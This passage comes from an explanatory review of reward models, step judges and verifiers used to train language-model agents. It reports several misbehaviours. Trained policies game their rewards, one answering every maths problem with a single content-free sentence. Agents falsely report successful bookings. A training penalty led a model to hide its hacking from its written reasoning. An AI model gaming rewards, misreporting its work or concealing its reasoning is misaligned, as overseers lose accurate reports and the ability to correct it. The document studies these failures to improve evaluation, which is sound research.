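Rewording had almost no effect, as it should with a good reward model. The other edits gave mixed results. Qwen's model penalised changed numbers heavily but hardly changed its score when the question was removed, and Skywork's often failed to penalise a false assumption. For unrelated questions, Tiwari and colleagues write that Skywork's model detects the mismatch reliably and Qwen's largely misses it, but the averages fit poorly with that description.

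In the training experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but accuracy peaked at 3–4%. With Qwen's reward model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero.

The two models learned to exploit their rewards in different ways. The model trained with Skywork's reward wrote elaborate but faulty solutions, while the model trained with Qwen's answered every problem with the single sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no mathematics and so no errors, which gives it a high step score. Because the reward is the lowest step score, the model earns a high reward without attempting the problem.

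To find out how much of the Skywork gain came from style, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the trained model's solutions to problems from the 2025 competition, which it had not practised on. The average rewards were:

- 0.246 for the model before training
- 0.641 after training
- 0.472 after training, with the solutions rephrased

Rephrasing removed 0.169 of the 0.395 that training had added, or 43%. The remaining 57% did not depend on the exact wording, but some of it could come from faulty arguments that the reward model overrates in any wording, rather than from better mathematics. The 43% measures the effect of wording only if rephrasing left the mathematics unchanged, which is harder to ensure when the original argument is muddled.

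### How both findings can be true

Rewording hardly changed the reward in the first test, but it removed almost half of the gain in the second. This may be partly because the first test used Skywork's 7-billion-parameter model and the second used its smaller version. But a single model could also produce both results, because editing ordinary solutions measures the average effect of style, while reinforcement learning searches for the style that raises the reward most.

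A test on ordinary examples can easily miss a cue that training will reinforce. Suppose a certain phrase raises the reward by 0.5 but occurs in only one of 1,000 ordinary solutions. Rephrasing all 1,000 removes the phrase from one solution, so the average reward falls by only 0.0005 and the reward model seems insensitive to wording. But a policy that happens to write the phrase during training receives a higher reward, writes it more often and ends up using it in every solution, which raises its average reward by about 0.5.

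The same reasoning applies to agents. A reward model may score the usual closing messages accurately but still overrate an unusual one. The lesson from Qwen's model also applies, because an agent that only scrolls or waits may avoid every visible error. Such a run would earn little or nothing from a reward for task progress.

The size of the failure may not carry over to agents. A small model working on competition problems has few correct solutions to learn from. If it succeeds 2% of the time, 85% of groups of eight attempts contain no success, and training on those groups can only favour some wrong answers over others. The small model also wrote everything the reward model read, except the question. An agent's trajectory includes pages and test outputs that the agent cannot simply make up, although it writes its thoughts and final report as freely as the small model writes a solution.

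The training results support the claim that a reward model can detect many errors and still be unsafe as the only reward. Tiwari and colleagues go further, concluding that current process reward models detect fluency rather than verify reasoning. That conclusion is too broad for the Qwen model, which lowered its reward by 0.85 on average when the numbers in the question no longer matched the solution.

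### Question-answering agents

Fan and colleagues never used their reward model, Agent-RRM, as the only training reward. For each attempt, they first checked the final answer against the known one and then added a fraction of the learned score:

reward = correctness + 0.3 × score

Correctness adds 1 or 0 to the reward, so right answers earn between 1 and 1.3 in total and wrong ones between 0 and 0.3. In another version, the agent also received Agent-RRM's written critique during training, tried again, and learned from both attempts. The table gives accuracy in percent for an agent based on Qwen3-8B. GAIA contains questions for general assistants, WebWalkerQA and xbench test web search, and Bamboogle contains questions that require combining facts.

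| Training reward | GAIA (text) | WebWalkerQA | xbench | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 34.0 | 43.5 | 32.0 | 61.6 |
| Correctness and score | 36.9 | 45.3 | 41.0 | 72.8 |
| Correctness, score and critiques | 43.7 | 46.2 | 43.0 | 76.8 |

A different language model compared the final answers with the known ones, so these gains are not just higher scores from Agent-RRM. But they are uneven. With the score alone, accuracy rose from 41.0% to 51.3% on GAIA's easiest questions but fell from 36.5% to 30.8% on the middle level. Accuracy also fell slightly on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 94.5% to 94.1%, although Fan and colleagues write that the score helped on all benchmarks.

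On GAIA, the critiques seem to help more than the score does. Part of their effect may come from the extra attempts, since the agent trained on twice as many runs per question. The original Qwen3-8B, with no further training, also improved when given one critique and a second try, from 21.4% to 25.2% on GAIA and from 29.0% to 35.5% on WebWalkerQA. It could not have learned to exploit the reward model, so the critiques probably identified some real errors, though a second try might have helped even without a critique.

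Fan and colleagues also tested different weights for the score on AIME problems and xbench. Performance was best with weights between 0.2 and 0.4 and declined slightly at 0.5. They suggest that a higher weight puts too much emphasis on the intermediate steps and too little on finishing the task.

### Computer-use agents

Shang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents*, scored the individual steps of agents that operate desktop software. Their judge is a general language model, Qwen3.6-27B, that follows a series of prompts and has no special training as a reward model. It first uses the agent's written responses to divide a run into groups of steps with the same subgoal. It then scores each action and each group between 0 and 1, according to whether it worked and what it contributed, and the two scores give

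step reward = action score × (0.1 + 0.9 × group score)

In the failed hotel run, each click that set the right dates might have an action score of 0.8 and belong to a group with a score of 1. Its step reward would then be 0.8, even though the booking failed. The false report at the end would count as harmful and get no reward. Under the judge's instructions, the agent's own account is not enough to show that an action worked ("Thought alone is insufficient").

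Shang and colleagues trained the agent UI-TARS-1.5-7B on 75 tasks in Chrome and two LibreOffice programs. They standardised the step rewards and added half of the result to the usual advantage, which was computed from OSWorld's own check of the final state. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over three evaluations.

| Training reward | All 140 tasks | 65 held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
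| No further training | 22.6 | 0.0 |
| Final check only | 30.4 | 6.2 |
| Final check and step rewards from *SeekJudge* | 31.4 | 6.2 |
| Final check and Shang and colleagues' step rewards | 34.5 | 9.2 |

The held-out tasks are those the original agent had not solved in 32 attempts. The improvement on these tasks, from 6.2% to 9.2%, amounts to about two tasks. On all 140 tasks, the gain over the final check alone is 4.1 points, but repeated evaluations of the same trained agent had a standard deviation of more than 5 points. The result is promising but could partly be due to chance.

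Simpler step rewards did not help. On the LibreOffice Impress tasks, the agent averaged 41.6% when trained with the final check alone, 43.3% with the full method, and 38.1% when the judge divided runs into fixed windows of five screenshots instead of subgoals. The fixed-window judge also agreed with human labels for single steps less often than the subgoal judge (73.4% against 81.2%). The results are noisy, but they hint that an inaccurate step reward can be worse than none, even with a reliable check at the end.

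### Pressure on the agent's thoughts

The reward models of Shum and colleagues and of Fan and colleagues, and the judge of Shang and colleagues, all take as input text that the agent writes while working on the task. Reinforcement learning adjusts this text along with the agent's actions. Suppose two attempts at the hotel task fail in the same way. In one, the agent's last thought is "There is a notice about the card, but I will report the booking anyway." In the other, it is "The booking went through." If the reward model gives the candid attempt a lower score, training makes the candid thought less likely, without necessarily improving the agent's actions.

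*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a related incident at Google, in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally reached a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task as intended. The figures come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes.

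During this small training run, which was not part of any production model, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the reward no longer took the reasoning as input, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. Google cites the incident as a reason for not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

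The incident was a single small run, and it involved a penalty for hacking rather than a reward model trained on trajectories. But a reward model that gives lower scores to admissions of failure would exert the same kind of pressure without anyone intending it. Shum, Fan and Shang and their colleagues judge their methods mainly by task success, which could rise even as an agent's thoughts became less candid about the tasks it failed. The next reward model trained on that agent's runs would then have less honest evidence to learn from.

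## Attempts to make reward models depend less on superficial cues

Accepting fewer failed runs is weak evidence that a reward model relies less on superficial cues, because the model may only have become stricter. A model that rejected every run would accept no failures at all. To distinguish the two explanations, evaluators need to measure the share of real successes the model rejects and, ideally, test whether its judgments change when the cue changes but the outcome stays the same. Few of the proposed remedies have been evaluated in both ways.

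### Training on false successes

Sun and colleagues trained two open reward models, OS-Shepherd-9B and OS-Shepherd-35B, from Qwen3.5 models with 9 and 35 billion parameters. The first stage of training used reasoning distillation on OS-Shepherd-100K. The distilled models still accepted many false successes, so the second stage focused on these errors. The researchers chose runs on which the distilled model's most probable answer was wrong but some of its randomly sampled answers were right. They added some ordinary successes to keep the model from rejecting too many runs.

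For each run, the model writes a group of eight judgments. A correct verdict receives a reward of 1, a wrong verdict in the required format receives 0.1, and anything else receives 0. The choice of runs matters because, with GRPO, the model learns only from groups in which the rewards differ. If the model judges a run correctly 30% of the time, 94% of groups contain both right and wrong verdicts, compared with only 8% if it judges the run correctly 1% of the time.

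The table compares the original models with the final ones on OSReward and its hard set, so it shows the combined effect of both stages.

| Model | Successes rejected, all runs | Failures accepted, all runs | Successes rejected, hard set | Failures accepted, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.1% | 40.1% | 2.3% | 85.9% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 13.4% | 14.0% | 33.7% | 42.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 7.6% | 25.5% | 16.3% | 63.1% |
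| OS-Shepherd-35B | 15.0% | 13.8% | 31.4% | 39.9% |

After training, the smaller model accepts about 151 fewer failures across all runs but rejects about 54 more successes. If a developer used it to filter training data, failures would make up 18% of the runs kept, down from 35%. On the hard set, it rejects a third of the successes.

Signal detection theory offers a rough way to separate strictness from the ability to tell success from failure. It assumes that a judge's internal scores for successes and failures follow two bell curves of equal width. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is

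d′ = z(share of successes accepted) − z(share of failures accepted)

where z converts a share into the matching point on a standard bell curve. A stricter threshold lowers both shares but leaves d′ unchanged. On the full set, d′ is 2.5 for Qwen3.5-9B and 2.2 for OS-Shepherd-9B. For the larger model it is 2.1 both before and after training. The first of these values is imprecise because the original 9B model rejected only about five successes. Still, the figures give no sign that training made either model better at distinguishing success from failure.

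Sun and colleagues attribute most of the gain in accuracy to the first stage. They say that the second stage hardly changes how well the model separates successes from failures, and mainly makes it catch more failures but miss more successes. This can be worthwhile when including a failure labelled as a success in the training data does more harm than leaving out a real success.

The hard set also favours strict judges, because 70% of its runs are failures. OS-Shepherd-9B is more accurate on it than the prompted judge Gemini 3 Flash (60.2% against 57.0%), but Gemini 3 Flash leads by 65.2% to 61.9% if successes and failures count equally. OS-Shepherd has a clearer advantage in cost over the most accurate judges. Sun and colleagues estimate that the 51,200 verdicts in a modest reinforcement learning run would cost about $68 with OS-Shepherd-9B and $2,300 with GPT-5.5.

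The stricter behaviour carried over to three benchmarks that were not in the training data. On OSWorld and AndroidWorld, which cover desktop and phone tasks, OS-Shepherd-9B caught far more failures than any general Qwen judge. On WebArena, it avoided the extreme leniency of the original 9B model. It also recognised somewhat fewer successes, so accuracy averaged over successes and failures stayed roughly the same. The labels came from each benchmark's own checking program. Lù and colleagues found that such programs reject many real successes on web tasks, so a stricter judge may agree with them partly because it makes the same mistakes.

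None of these results show whether OS-Shepherd gives less weight to the agent's own account, because Sun and colleagues removed the agent's thoughts only when testing prompted judges.

### Adding test results to the learned score

Running a coding agent's code provides evidence that the agent cannot create by writing a confident report. Jain and colleagues combined their trained reward model with two kinds of tests. The project's existing tests check whether a patch breaks something that used to work. A separate 32-billion-parameter testing agent explores the project and writes a script of ten new tests for the reported problem.

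The combined score of an attempt is

hybrid score = tests passed + learned score, if the learned score is among the *n* highest
hybrid score = −∞, otherwise

where "tests passed" counts the new tests, and is set to zero for any patch that does worse on the existing tests than the best candidate. The learned score lies between 0 and 1, so among the attempts on the shortlist it only breaks ties. In this invented example, the three attempts with the highest learned scores are eligible:

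| Attempt | Patch | Learned score | New tests passed | Hybrid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Wrong, with a confident summary | 0.9 | 6 | 6.9 |
| B | Correct | 0.7 | 8 | 8.7 |
| C | Wrong | 0.6 | 8 | 8.6 |
| D | Wrong | 0.2 | 9 | −∞ |

The learned score alone would select A, and the tests alone would select D. The hybrid score selects B.

Jain and colleagues used each method to choose among 26 attempts at every problem in SWE-bench Verified. Choosing by the tests alone solved 43.7% of the problems, by the learned score alone 42.8%, and by the hybrid 51.0%. The hybrid's result fell to 47.4% with only the existing tests and to 49.8% without the shortlist, so both the new tests and the shortlist contributed.

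Many of the new tests were poor. Some passed on the original, faulty code and so did not reproduce the problem. Others failed even on the correct fix, usually because of errors in the tests. Such tests often give every patch the same result, in which case they do not affect the ranking. Tests that fail correct patches and pass wrong ones are rare but dangerous. For example, if a function should return an empty list when it receives no input, the testing agent might mistakenly write a test that requires it to return nothing. That test would reject the right fix and accept a wrong one.

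The shortlist limits this damage because a wrong patch must first receive a high score from the learned model. It also lets superficial cues affect the result, since a correct patch with an unconvincing write-up may not make the shortlist. The hybrid makes the final choice depend on the learned model less often, but it doesn't change that model, which relies on the agent's thoughts as much as before.

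Because the verifier always selects one attempt, its closest equivalent to a rejection rate is how often it picks an incorrect patch when a correct one is available. Of the 322 problems with at least one correct attempt, this happened on 108 with the learned score alone and on 67 with the hybrid.

The method needs a working copy of the project and additional runs of the testing agent, but these runs can be a good use of computation. With 16 attempts per problem, the share of problems solved was 47.6%. Adding five more attempts raised it to 48.4%, while adding five more runs of the testing agent instead raised it to 49.3%.

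### Training pairs that change one attribute

Where no tests exist, developers can try to build training data in which superficial cues don't predict the label. In Crome, Srivastava and colleagues' method for chat reward models, a language model lists the attributes that determine the quality of an answer, such as factuality. It then rewrites the answer to improve or worsen one of them. The two versions form a training pair in which it is known which is better.

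Correcting a fact may also make an answer longer, so these pairs could introduce cues of their own. Srivastava and colleagues therefore attach pairs of answers to an unrelated question, which neither answer addresses, and label them as ties. If *d* is the difference between the two scores, the loss for a tie is

loss = −½ [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)]

The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. The reward model learns not to score an answer higher for length or polish when neither answer is useful, and nobody has to list the cues in advance.

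Srivastava and colleagues tested the method on reWordBench, which changes the wording or format of questions and answers but not their meaning, for example by paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant text. A Crome model based on Gemma-2-9B did better than the comparison models on 21 of the 23 kinds of change. It also got 87.8% of the unchanged pairs right, compared with 81.2% for a standard reward model and 82.5% for RRM, an earlier method that also adds training pairs.

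The share of accuracy lost through the changes is a better measure of sensitivity to wording. It was 19.8% for Crome and 21.5% for RRM, so much of Crome's lead over RRM came from higher overall accuracy. In a second experiment, where a smaller open model wrote the training pairs, the average scores imply a loss of about 26% for the standard reward model and 20% for Crome. Crome seems to reduce dependence on wording, but a good deal remains.

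Srivastava and colleagues also checked whether Crome led to more refusals of harmless requests, a side effect that resembles rejecting real successes. When they used Crome to choose among a chat model's answers, compliance with harmful requests fell and refusals of harmless ones stayed about the same.

A version for trajectories would need more than rewritten text, because an agent's success depends on the environment. A developer could run the hotel task twice with the same actions and closing message, once with a valid card and once with an expired one. The two runs would differ only in the final page and in whether the booking went through. Mohammadi's faulty customer-support runs come close to this.

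The tie pairs could keep a run unchanged and vary only its closing message. But if "Your room is booked" and "The payment failed" earn the same score after a failed run, an agent trained with that score has no incentive to report the failure. The developer would need a separate reward for honest reports. Attaching two hotel runs to an unrelated instruction, such as cancelling a train ticket, avoids this problem, but the reward model learns less from these pairs because it could recognise that the runs concern the wrong task without learning to check whether a booking exists.

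### Separating features inside the model

Yang and colleagues keep the original training pairs and change the structure of the reward model. In their CausalRM, also built for chat and mathematics, only the causal part of the model's internal summary determines the reward. Three further components shape the split between this part and the non-causal one:

- A decoder has to reconstruct the full summary from the two parts, which discourages the model from discarding information.
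- A second predictor tries to guess people's preferences from the non-causal part, and training adjusts the split to make it fail.
- A penalty limits how much information the causal part can hold.

The design does not guarantee that a superficial cue ends up in the non-causal part. In the experiment with the phrase "Sure, here is the response:", the labels alone made the phrase look as relevant as a correct fact. The second predictor would therefore push the phrase out of the non-causal part, and the decoder would help keep it in the causal part. Only the limit on the causal part counteracts this.

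Nevertheless, CausalRM's accuracy on pairs fell only 1.7 points in that experiment, from 72.3% with the original data to 70.6% with the altered data, while the standard reward model's fell 11.4 points. This is direct evidence that CausalRM depends less on one cue. On correct mathematics solutions, its rewards barely varied with length, whereas the comparison models tended to give longer solutions lower rewards. Because CausalRM only ranks answers, these tests do not measure how often it would reject a successful one.

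CausalRM also improved results in reinforcement learning. A language model trained with it averaged 74.0% on two familiar mathematics benchmarks, compared with 67.8% for one trained with the standard reward model. InfoRM, an earlier method that limits information without splitting it, lost only 4 points in the phrase experiment, but a language model trained with it on mathematics fell from 66.9% to 48.0%. A single test is therefore not enough to judge a reward model, because one that resists a known phrase in chat can still have weaknesses that appear when it is used for training elsewhere.

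To score trajectories, CausalRM would need to train on agent runs in which superficial cues don't match the outcome, such as failed runs with a confident announcement and successful runs without one. It would also have to compress a long run into one internal summary without losing details as small as a red notice on the last page. Yang and colleagues leave process reward models and multi-turn conversations to future work.

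### Rubrics learned from misjudged runs

Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, changed only the judge's instructions. Their judge, Qwen2.5-7B, starts with a general rubric and scores agent runs whose outcomes are known. A language model then reads the runs the judge got wrong and their true outcomes, and rewrites the rubric to describe the evidence the judge should have used. The procedure keeps a new rubric if it makes the judge at least as accurate on a separate set of runs as the best rubric so far.

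On τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service for shops and airlines, this took 111 labelled runs and about 200 judgments. The final rubric had five criteria, including whether the agent used tools without errors and whether it fulfilled the request. The table shows the results on 62 new runs.

| Rubric | Failures accepted | Successes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| General | 9 of 52 | 2 of 10 |
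| Learned | 6 of 52 | 2 of 10 |

Quinn and colleagues describe this as accepting failures about half as often, but the drop from nine to six is one third. If the two rubrics were equally good, three differences would still all go in the same direction by chance about one time in four. On WebShop, an online shopping benchmark, accepted failures fell only from 23 to 22 of 47.

The three runs involved the agent's own account of what it had done. In one, the booking tool returned an error because the payment amounts did not add up, yet the agent reported a successful booking. In another, the agent described the savings from downgrading some flights but never made the change. The judge accepted both runs with the general rubric and rejected them with the learned one. However, it counted the payment error mainly under the criterion for authenticating the customer, so the criteria do not always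 explain its verdicts.

The learned rubric did not make the judge reject more successes, but the judge was already rejecting eight out of ten. Its scores ranked successes above failures no better than chance, and a judge that rejected every run would have been right 84% of the time, compared with 77% for this one. These results are weak evidence of how a learned rubric would affect a stronger judge. The procedure is easy to try because it doesn't change the judge's parameters. Showing the judge four labelled examples is even easier, but on τ-bench this raised the number of accepted failures to 17.

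### Verifiers that use tools

A judge may not be able to check a claim by reading alone, even if a rubric tells it to. *AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gave a verifier of mathematics solutions access to Python. A forward pass checks whether each step follows from the previous ones, and a backward pass starts from the answer and checks whether it meets all the conditions of the problem. In each pass, the verifier makes a plan, carries it out with calculations where needed, and answers "True" or "False".

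Zhang, Fu and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B to do both. They first trained it to imitate 15,000 generated verifications that had reached the correct verdict, then used reinforcement learning on another 50,000 examples. The table shows how often each verifier picked a correct solution from 128 candidates.

| Verifier | MATH500 | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, not trained as a verifier | 72.4% | 92.2% | 36.7% |
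| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model | 70.2% | 95.4% | 46.7% |
| Trained verifier with tools | 79.0% | 93.3% | 53.3% |

The lead over the process reward model on AIME is two of 30 problems. Tools account for only part of the improvement, since a version without them also clearly outperformed the original model, and the full verifier used Python only 1.6 times per solution on average. Much of the gain probably comes from the training and from checking solutions for longer. The full verifier wrote about three times as much text as the original model and took 2.7 times as long.

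These results show higher accuracy, but they do not isolate the effect of any one superficial cue. That would require presenting the same error in more and less convincing styles. The closest evidence on correct solutions being rejected comes from an experiment in which another model revised its solutions after reading the verifier's critique. On a set of Chinese exam problems, revisions based on the trained verifier's critiques corrected a wrong solution in 40.3% of cases and made a correct one wrong in 1.8%, compared with 31.2% and 3.4% for critiques from the original Qwen3-4B.

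A tool could help a verifier check some agent tasks even when only the stored record remains. In the spending report described by Sanayei and colleagues, adding up the purchases that the agent had retrieved would show that the total was wrong. Confirming a hotel booking is harder because the verifier would have to open the user's list of reservations while the site is still in the state in which the agent left it. The check must also leave the environment unchanged. Quinn and colleagues point out that in a live system, nobody should issue a refund or place an order just to grade an agent. A verifier with read-only access to the reservations could check the booking without that risk.
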